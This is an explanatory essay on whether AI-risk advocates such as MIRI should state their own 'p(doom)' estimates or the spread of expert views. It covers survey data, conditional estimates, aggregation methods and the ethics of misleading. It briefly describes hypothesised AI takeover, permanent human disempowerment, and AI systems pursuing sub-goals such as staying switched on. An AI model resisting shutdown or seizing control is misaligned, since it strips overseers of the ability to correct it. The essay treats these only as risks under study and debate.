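# Should AI risk advocates publicize their own doom estimates or the field's spread of views?

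## What a doom estimate is, and how the dispute arose

A doom estimate, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers and the online communities around them began exchanging such numbers, and since 2023 the practice has spread to newspapers and legislatures. Estimates from people who know the subject well range from less than 1% to more than 95%. Anyone who campaigns about AI risk therefore has to decide whether to give people who have not followed the argument their own estimate, the range of estimates among informed people, or both. The choice matters especially for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders sit near the top of that range and which now puts public communication and policy ahead of research.

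### The exchange of December 2024

In December 2024, Mitch, who had worked on MIRI's communications team for six months, described the team's rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place. Staff say only what they believe, label their conjectures, express their uncertainty, and ask for exactly the policy they think necessary. The post also shows that MIRI has little uncertainty about the main point. Mitch places the claim that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival alongside the fact that water flows downhill.

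Seth Herd, who writes about alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), praised the rules in his reply but objected to the certainty. He argued that saying "if we build it we all die" exaggerates what people collectively know and makes it easy for opponents to mock the "doomers" as either foolish about how much they know or deliberately deceptive. Herd had his own considered opinion about how hard alignment will be, but given the range of expert opinion, he thought it fairest to say that nobody knows yet. He named two researchers, Pope and Belrose, who have argued publicly that AI is easy to control. He strongly disagreed with them but thought it hard to deny that they were experts.

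Herd also thought the modest version would alarm people quite enough. If some experts say 99% and others say 1%, the public can conclude that the experts as a body do not know, and something like an even chance of everyone dying is plenty to act on. (He later added that some people would hear "50%" and say "roll the dice", though he expected most of humanity to be appalled.)

A MIRI employee, who stressed that the views were personal, answered that MIRI does not claim to speak for the field. The employee said that MIRI presents its views as its own, as one of many voices that decision-makers hear, and that anyone who wants an organisation devoted to gathering and reporting expert consensus can help found one. The employee also argued that it would be dishonest for speakers who are sure, as MIRI's leaders are known to be, to say of themselves "we're really not sure". Another worry was that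 an organisation that promises to argue only in line with consensus may commit itself to acting against its own beliefs. The employee was unsure whether consensus messaging persuades better, since nearly everyone in policy already opens with "the science says".

Both made concessions. The employee did not object to citing experts with lower doom estimates, and said that drafts then in production did so. Herd admitted that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's claims. He also said that he had never wanted MIRI to pose as the voice of scientific consensus. He thought it would be enough to say that different experts believe very different things, and that this would be just as honest as reporting one's own opinion.

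Herd concluded that the two of them were talking past each other, and part of the trouble was the pronoun. His "we" was humanity, which taken together is unsure. The employee's "we" was MIRI. But several real disagreements survive once one has sorted that out:

- Whether an advocate who is nearly certain, and who tells the public only that experts disagree, has misled anyone.
- Whether near-certainty is a reasonable state to be in on a question this theoretical, when other people who have studied it come down elsewhere. Herd called a belief above 99% almost certainly hubris. The employee thought that the views of MIRI's leaders were valuable partly because they did not follow the trend of the discourse.
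- Whether listeners take "MIRI thinks" as one organisation's opinion or as the verdict of the people who study AI risk.
- Whether an honest report of disagreement would alarm people enough to win the policies MIRI wants.
- Whether a very high number damages the credibility of MIRI, and with it the credibility of everyone else who asks for caution.

### One number, many questions

Herd and the employee could see that they disagreed, but people comparing doom estimates often can't tell whether they do. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) listed some of the things the term can refer to: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across the board), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at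 nearly every mental task). These probabilities could be very different, and disputes about them involve different questions, such as whether present language models can lead to AGI at all, how quickly AGI would turn into superintelligence, and how hard a superintelligence would be to align.

Doom estimates differ in the outcome they refer to as well as the date. In the technical literature, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control to machines. A commenter on King's post illustrated the resulting confusion with two invented speakers. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob asks why AIs would kill everyone and gives his own p(doom) as 5%, meaning extinction. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is much worried about extinction. Their two numbers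 obscure a serious disagreement about whether disempowerment is acceptable, which Bob thinks it is for the sake of progress.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, published a list of estimates from which a journalist could truthfully have reported his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes counted as doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* includes most of the list. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave a 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons connected with building AI, such as a more destructive war, which brings the total for most humans dying to 20%. He gave another 15% to humanity ruining its prospects in some other way during a period of very fast change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. Adding the 22%, 9% and 15%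 gives 46%, his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

This matters more now that the numbers have a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, and set several prominent estimates side by side. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% for extinction, with no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. A reader would naturally assume that all three were estimating the same thing.

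### Conditional and unconditional estimates

The ambiguity with the largest effect on public argument is probably the condition. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given some assumption, and an unconditional estimate also takes in how likely the assumption is to hold. Suppose an advocate thinks that there is a 95% chance of doom if anyone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that someone builds it. The probability of doom by that route is

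0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

To complete the estimate, the advocate would add the chance of doom in worlds where nobody builds superintelligence. If doom has a 2% chance in those worlds, this adds 0.02 × 0.50, or one percentage point, bringing the total to 48.5%.

This person can honestly give either 95%, the chance of doom if superintelligence is built, or 47.5%, the chance that it is built and causes doom. A legislator deciding whether to permit the technology needs the first figure. The second can change even when the advocate's view of the danger doesn't. If the advocate comes to expect a treaty and lowers the chance of anyone building superintelligence from 50% to 20%, the second figure drops to 19%. Somebody else might also arrive at 47.5% by thinking superintelligence 95% likely and the chance of doom if it is built 50%, despite disagreeing with the advocate about both probabilities.

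Christiano's estimates vary widely depending on what they assume. In the discussion of his list, he put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, though he warned that "no effort" is not a fully coherent assumption. His statement in September 2026, on the day he joined OpenAI's board, was also conditional. Axios quoted him as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

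Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, dislikes the term p(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he objected that one wants "action-conditional doom" and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He also said that people use the figure socially as a kind of astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post's milder advice was to keep using numbers, preferably ranges, but to separate the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon" with present techniques from the overall chance.

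Commenters found problems with conditional estimates as well. One pointed out that nobody will build superintelligence with exactly the present techniques, so the conditional number may overstate the real danger, and that people will still quote it as a forecast. Another thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. That seems right to me, since a number stated with its condition gives more information than a bare number or a refusal to give one.

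The slogan that Herd objected to, "if we build it we all die", is conditional, and the employee defended it on that basis. The employee said it does not require alignment to be hard, only that on the default path people build superintelligence before they have solved alignment (if alignment happens by default, the slogan is false). The slogan also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which a third commenter doubted. Even if such a system had almost totally alien goals and full control of the world, this commenter thought "we all die" only 25–50% likely to be a good description, because the system might have reasons to trade or might be very slightly kind. If the advocate in the example above used "doom" to mean takeover and accepted that range, the 47.5% for takeover would become roughly 12–24% for everyone dying.

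### How MIRI came to public advocacy

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the organisation began in 2000 with founders who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It spent most of the next two decades building a research community and doing technical work. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push of the previous few years had "largely failed".

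The pessimism became notorious on 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky published the post that people now call "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in the log-odds of survival, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of surviving. On that scale, going from a one-in-a-thousand chance to two in a thousand is worth about as much as going from a third to a half, roughly one bit, so work can be worth doing even when the percentage still rounds to zero. Given the date, some readers wondered whether he meant it. A colleague replied, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the post honestly described how he saw things and that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. Yudkowsky has since said that the post never tried to give an absolute number. That is true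 in a narrow sense, but he wrote in it of doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", which leaves little doubt that he thought they were close to zero.

Views within his organisation, MIRI, varied. The year before, five of its researchers had answered a survey on how likely it was that AI systems failing to do what people intend would drastically reduce the value of the future. Three said 70% or less, and two said 96% or more.

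MIRI's strategy changed in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made them gloomier about the time left for research. The public and policymakers were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's leaders still thought policy was very unlikely to save anyone, but they rated everything else they knew of as even less likely to. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in the announcement of the new strategy. She expected more from technical research that could persuade scientific advisers, regulators and laboratories, and from building an academic consensus on the risks, than from philosophical arguments for the public.

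MIRI then published its communications strategy in May 2024. Its stated objective, "Shut it Down", was to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. Short of that, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later if they decide to. MIRI rejected advice to be more diplomatic. It argued that plenty of other organisations were already doing coalition politics, that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while saying something weaker in public, and that audiences had grown numb to such manoeuvring. Its main argument was that a demand this large would get nowhere without the full message behind it. MIRI accepted that some people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term. It did not expect to convince a supermajority of AI experts, and did not think it needed to,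 so its plan assumed that experts would continue to disagree.

That plan included a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. It came out in September 2025, a month after MIRI's *The Problem*, a free introduction to the same danger, appeared on LessWrong. Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in interviews such as Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), and the book became a controversial bestseller. Its title is a conditional estimate without a number, and it doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or how many informed people agree that everyone would then die.

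### What an advocate can say

An advocate who states only their own estimate says, in effect, "I think that if anyone builds this, we will almost certainly die." MIRI mostly speaks this way. The listener learns what the speaker believes but not how unusual that belief is.

Reporting only the spread of views means describing how a specified group's estimates are distributed. An average is not enough, because it would be the same for a group in which everyone says 50% and a group in which half say 99% and half say 1%, though their states of knowledge are very different. The choice of group matters just as much, and summaries can make the field look less worried than it is. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that in 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, AI catastrophe at 1–10% over the next century.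 The commenter's private correspondence at the time suggested that more than 80% of specialists put the existential risk above 10%. Private correspondence is weak evidence about a field, but the complaint shows that reports of expert opinion depend a good deal on which experts are asked.

Advocates who leave numbers out still have to choose between giving their own estimate and reporting the field's spread. King recommends telling general audiences simply that AI is risky, arguing that explicit probabilities strike most people as weird. But an advocate who says "this will probably kill us" is still giving a personal estimate, while "the experts are split" describes the spread.

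An advocate can also give both, but again the figures may depend on different conditions. Someone might say, "I put it at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence, while the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey said 5%." These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers were asked for an unconditional probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment over the next hundred years. If the speaker thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time, the figure to compare with the researchers' 5% is about 48%.

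## What the field's spread of views is

An advocate who wants to report what "the field" thinks first has to decide who belongs to it. Machine learning researchers understand the technology, but few are especially good at forecasting. People who work on AI safety know the arguments best, but many of them chose the work because the arguments had already persuaded them. Professional forecasters have track records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and many of them know little about AI. Pollsters have surveyed all three groups, but rarely asked them exactly the same question, and the median estimates range from about 2% to 25%.

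### AI researchers

Most people who quote AI researchers on extinction are quoting an October 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The team asked about half of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a comparably severe and permanent way. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Using the same data, Kauk found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to about three times the median.

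The other half of the respondents saw slightly different wordings, and their answers give reason to doubt that these numbers are careful estimates. One group gave the probability that human inability to control AI would lead to the same outcome. Their answers should have been lower, since that is only one of the ways AI could cause it, but they were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Another group considered only the next 100 years and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

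The survey also included a conditional question, which is the closest match to an advocate's "if anyone builds it". Respondents were told to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. Assuming that the technology arrives should raise the estimate, or at least not lower it, yet this mean is well below the unconditional 16.2%. The most likely explanation is the format, since people who have to divide 100% among several outcomes may assign less to the worst one.

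Wording can matter far more than this. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react the same way, but the result is a reason not to rely on the difference between 5% and, say, 2%.

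Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited criticized the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some made respondents assume a technology that not every researcher expects. He also doubted that most respondents had done careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation and guessed that other busy people would too, which would tilt the sample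 towards junior researchers and those keen to be heard.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the word "extinction". Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which roughly caps the share of safety specialists. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

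That last result makes it hard to argue that safety enthusiasts produced the median, but they could still have raised the mean. If the 10.3% with a particular interest gave 50% on average, they alone would account for about five of the mean's sixteen points. The result also doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint about quality, and may even strengthen it, because a 5% answer from someone who has barely thought about human extinction isn't much evidence. Grace more or less grants this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and values them partly because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low.

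These answers are now three years old, so they shouldn't be presented as what AI researchers think today. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and promised the results soon, but Kauk was still working from the 2023 data in November 2026. That month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The two questions are too different to establish a trend. Support for a slowdown also doesn't reveal anyone's doom estimate, because a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 3% could easily think that is far too much risk.

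### What a probability leaves out

A team at University College London objected to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because this treats them all as forecasters and gives them no chance to say that they worry about something else. It instead asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sums up the result as "our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 4,260 people took part and that the team thought a few powerful people had drowned out the wide range of views among researchers.

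The London survey's results don't necessarily describe a different field from the one AI Impacts polled. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, because disinformation is already here. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought much like this, since 86% of those asked said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Advocates would therefore be mistaken to cite the London survey as evidence that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, or the 5% as evidence that researchers worry a great deal about it. According to AI Impacts, the London survey also had a response rate of only 4%.

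People who give the same estimate can still disagree about nearly all the beliefs behind it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines those beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS (one of the largest machine learning conferences), along with about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. The 111 people who responded (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements.

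Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may come to resist control. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, but a campaigner on either side could quote only the one that supports their case.

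Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is tempting to conclude that researchers would worry more if they read more. The correlation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to learn the vocabulary. (The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.)

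The comparison between professions is less reliable. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people, most of them from the same fellowship.

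### People who work on AI safety

A more recent poll reached people closer to the advocates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine people, or 15%, said 70% or more.

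The question does not mention AI, so a respondent who feared nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have counted those too. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. If the answers were consistent, the 25% is therefore an upper bound on the group's median estimate of doom from AI. The respondents also differed in how they understood disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad.

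When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers objected to the sample. One argued that the invitations favoured a particular cluster of organisations and ideas, and that the organisers gave the guests memos by prominent members of that cluster, then polled the guests and reported the result as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the guests themselves had voted most of the popular memos up the list, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading any. This reply answers the objection that the memos swayed the guests, but not the objection about the invitations.

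Another reader listed five schools of thought that differ from this cluster: MIRI, the campaigners of Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and people who study the social and political side of AI safety. A guest estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The reader who listed them was less worried about who was invited than about the averaging. This reader considered only a few people in each school key thinkers, and objected that a survey of such a large meeting averages their answers with those of many less central people. On that view, the spread that matters might be the disagreement among 15 or 20 people, which a larger survey would measure poorly, whatever its response rate.

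In the survey, people who know the safety arguments are far more worried than AI researchers in general, but most are nowhere near certain of doom. The survey therefore does not support the claim that they agree with MIRI.

### Forecasters and mixed panels

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round, from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100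 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

The rapid scenario is roughly the situation that MIRI warns about, so the 10% is a better comparison for a conditional estimate than the researchers' 5%. But it still measures something different. It counts a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction, which should push the number up, but it excludes a bloodless and permanent loss of control. The panel's "experts" are also a broad group. In an earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 were computer scientists. The others were 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers from policy think tanks.

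Superforecasters and AI specialists have disagreed before. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at about 2%, and specialists put it at 12%. The institute later brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned side, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An advocate's figure would therefore depend heavily on which group they chose to represent informed opinion.

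The word "catastrophe" needs as much care as "expert". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* described a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They considered 18 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy or democracy. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Both findings are worth knowing, but neither measures the chance that everyone will die, and a careless listener could take either as support for a p(doom) above 50%.

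### Who ends up in the sample

Each of these samples leaves people out for reasons connected with their beliefs, starting with their choice of career. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to go into AI safety, and someone who finds the idea silly rarely will, which raises the estimates of any group of safety leaders. Among AI researchers, people who expect disaster may refuse to build the technology or leave the field, so they are probably underrepresented among authors at the big conferences. "The people who know most" could therefore mean a group that leans towards alarm or away from it.

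The people invited then decide whether to answer. Grace expects safety researchers to be keener than average to take her survey, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. Dietterich shows that people refuse for the opposite reason. Some of the biases that AI Impacts could measure had no obvious link to doom. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often and gave higher estimates, so correcting for this alone would have raised the survey's estimates slightly. Women also responded less often, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

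When respondents are volunteers, who chooses to take part can affect the results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. The organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" progress and offered bands instead of a blank space, and two years had passed. Still, it seems likely that most of the gap comes from who chooses to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction.

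Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, gives eleven estimates, from Yann LeCun's of under 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.9%. Using the midpoint of each stated range, the median is 20% and the mean is about 41%. But journalists and campaigners repeat a person's number because it is striking or because the person is already famous, and these eleven people are not a random sample of any group. The list also mixes definitions. For example, the 46% it gives for Paul Christiano is the broadest of his several figures.

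### One spread, several messages

Depending on whom they quote and about what, advocates can truthfully report very different medians:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
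| Mixed expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Eleven well-known people (*The AI Risk Spectrum*) | "Doom", variously defined | 20% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

People who cite a single survey can still choose which result to report. Newspaper headlines about the 2023 survey said that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reported that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* used the mean from the 100-year question, 14.4%. Somebody who wanted to reassure people could have said that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.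 All of these are true of the same survey, but each would give a listener a different idea of how worried AI researchers are.

A small example shows how much depends on the method of combining estimates. Suppose four experts give 99%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The median is 5%. The mean is (99 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 28.5%. Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. This converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and turns the result back into a probability. Here 99% becomes odds of 99, and each 5% becomes 1/19, so the combined odds are

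(99 × 1/19 × 1/19 × 1/19)^(1/4) ≈ 0.347,

and the probability is 0.347 / 1.347, or about 26%.

The three methods treat the lone pessimist differently. The median would be the same if that person had said 6%. The mean is what a listener should believe if exactly one of the four is right and there is no way to tell which. The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to extreme confidence. If the pessimist moves from 99% to 99.99%, the mean rises only from 28.5% to 28.7%, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 26% to 52%. A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% makes the result that same value, whatever the other answers are. The 2023 survey contained both, so the geometric mean of odds is undefined there unless somebody first decides what to do with those respondents.

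Even analysts with no message to push have to make such choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that summarising the same survey's forecasts of when AI will arrive also required judgement calls about how to turn each person's answers into a distribution and how to combine the distributions.

Seth Herd suggests that if some experts say 99% and others 1%, the public can take the chance of disaster to be roughly even. With one expert on each side, all three methods give 50%. With nine experts at 1% and one at 99%, the mean is 10.8%, the geometric mean of odds is about 2.5% and the median is 1%. Herd's inference holds only if the two camps are about equal in size or in trustworthiness, and the surveys give no evidence that they are equal in size. At most about one in twenty researchers in the 2023 survey gave an estimate above 70%. Even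 among the safety leaders, the mean estimate was 34%, and that covered catastrophes of every kind.

Herd could answer that he was not tallying experts' views, only pointing out that experts as a body do not know, which the surveys support. But not knowing is different from assigning a probability of 50%. An advocate can accurately say that experts are deeply divided, but calling the risk a coin toss adds a number that none of these expert groups gave as its median.

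### When a range misleads

Giving only the lowest and highest estimates can also mislead. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the maker of a podcast search tool described the disagreement about p(doom) as running from 10% to 99%. The tool covered 392 episodes, mostly from shows about AI safety. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was at the top with 90–99%. The philosopher Will MacAskill was near the bottom with 10–20%, which the post called among the lowest estimates "in serious circles".

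Readers pointed out that this range left out everyone who gives a lower number or refuses to give one, and seemed to imply that such people are not serious. People who think the idea of p(doom) is mistaken rarely appear on these podcasts, and when they do, they tend to attack the question instead of answering it. The author accepted the criticism. He wrote that the range was true of the podcasts but did imply it was complete, and that the remark about serious circles was sloppy. The 2023 survey polled the largest group anyone had asked about this, and between 49% and 59% of its researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave less than 10%, the bottom of the range.

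A range wide enough to include everybody is true but nearly useless. Among 1,321 people, one answer of 0% and one of 100% are enough to make the range "0% to 100%", even if everyone else said 5%. People also tend to look at the middle of a range, so someone who hears "10% to 99%" and knows nothing else will probably settle on something near 55%, which is higher than the estimates of most of the safety leaders and of nearly all the AI researchers.

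Chatbots, by contrast, give too narrow a range. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% included references to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating a blend of what people have written. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. A listener who hears an advocate say 95% and asks a chatbot whether that is normal will most likely get an answer of around 10%, with little sign of how widely people's estimates vary.

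## Whether honesty requires stating one's own estimate

An advocate can describe a survey of doom estimates accurately and still give listeners a false idea of what the advocate thinks. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe could truthfully tell a legislator that informed people's estimates run from below 1% to above 95%. Some people who work on AI safety call such answers cowardly, and a few call them lies. Whether these critics are right depends on what a speaker owes a listener beyond saying true things.

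### Lying, misleading, withholding and candour

Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the standard definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, gives the example of a non-statistician addressing a credulous audience. Saying "I'm an expert on statistics" would be a lie, but "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" could be true and still lead the audience to believe the speaker is an expert.

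To withhold a belief is to leave it unsaid without suggesting anything false about it, as when a doctor won't discuss politics with patients. A candid person goes further and volunteers what they believe on the point at issue, even if nobody asks.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how true sentences can mislead. He observed that people in conversation normally assume they are cooperating. They expect one another to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to stay relevant, to be clear, and to give as much information as the conversation requires. When an answer seems to fall short, the listener looks for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating.

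In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to plan a route with, but the speaker seems to be trying to help, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way a conversational implicature. If the speaker does know the town, they have deceived their companion with a true statement.

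A speaker who knows which town someone lives in can honestly keep it secret. They can openly decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed", in Grice's example), or they can cancel the implicature that they don't know the town by adding that they do but would rather not say. An advocate could likewise report the spread of views and add, "I have a firm opinion of my own, which I'm leaving out." This would sound odd, but nobody would conclude that the advocate had no opinion.

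Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it isn't, other things being equal, so outside some special contexts a person who feels they must deceive might as well lie. Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's trust in what the speaker implies as well as what they assert. Webber (2015), in *Honesty Distinguishes Lying From Misleading*, defends the more common view that lying is worse. Webber argues that people need to rely on one another for information, and that lying damages a speaker's credibility in both what they assert and what they imply, while misleading damages it only in what they imply.

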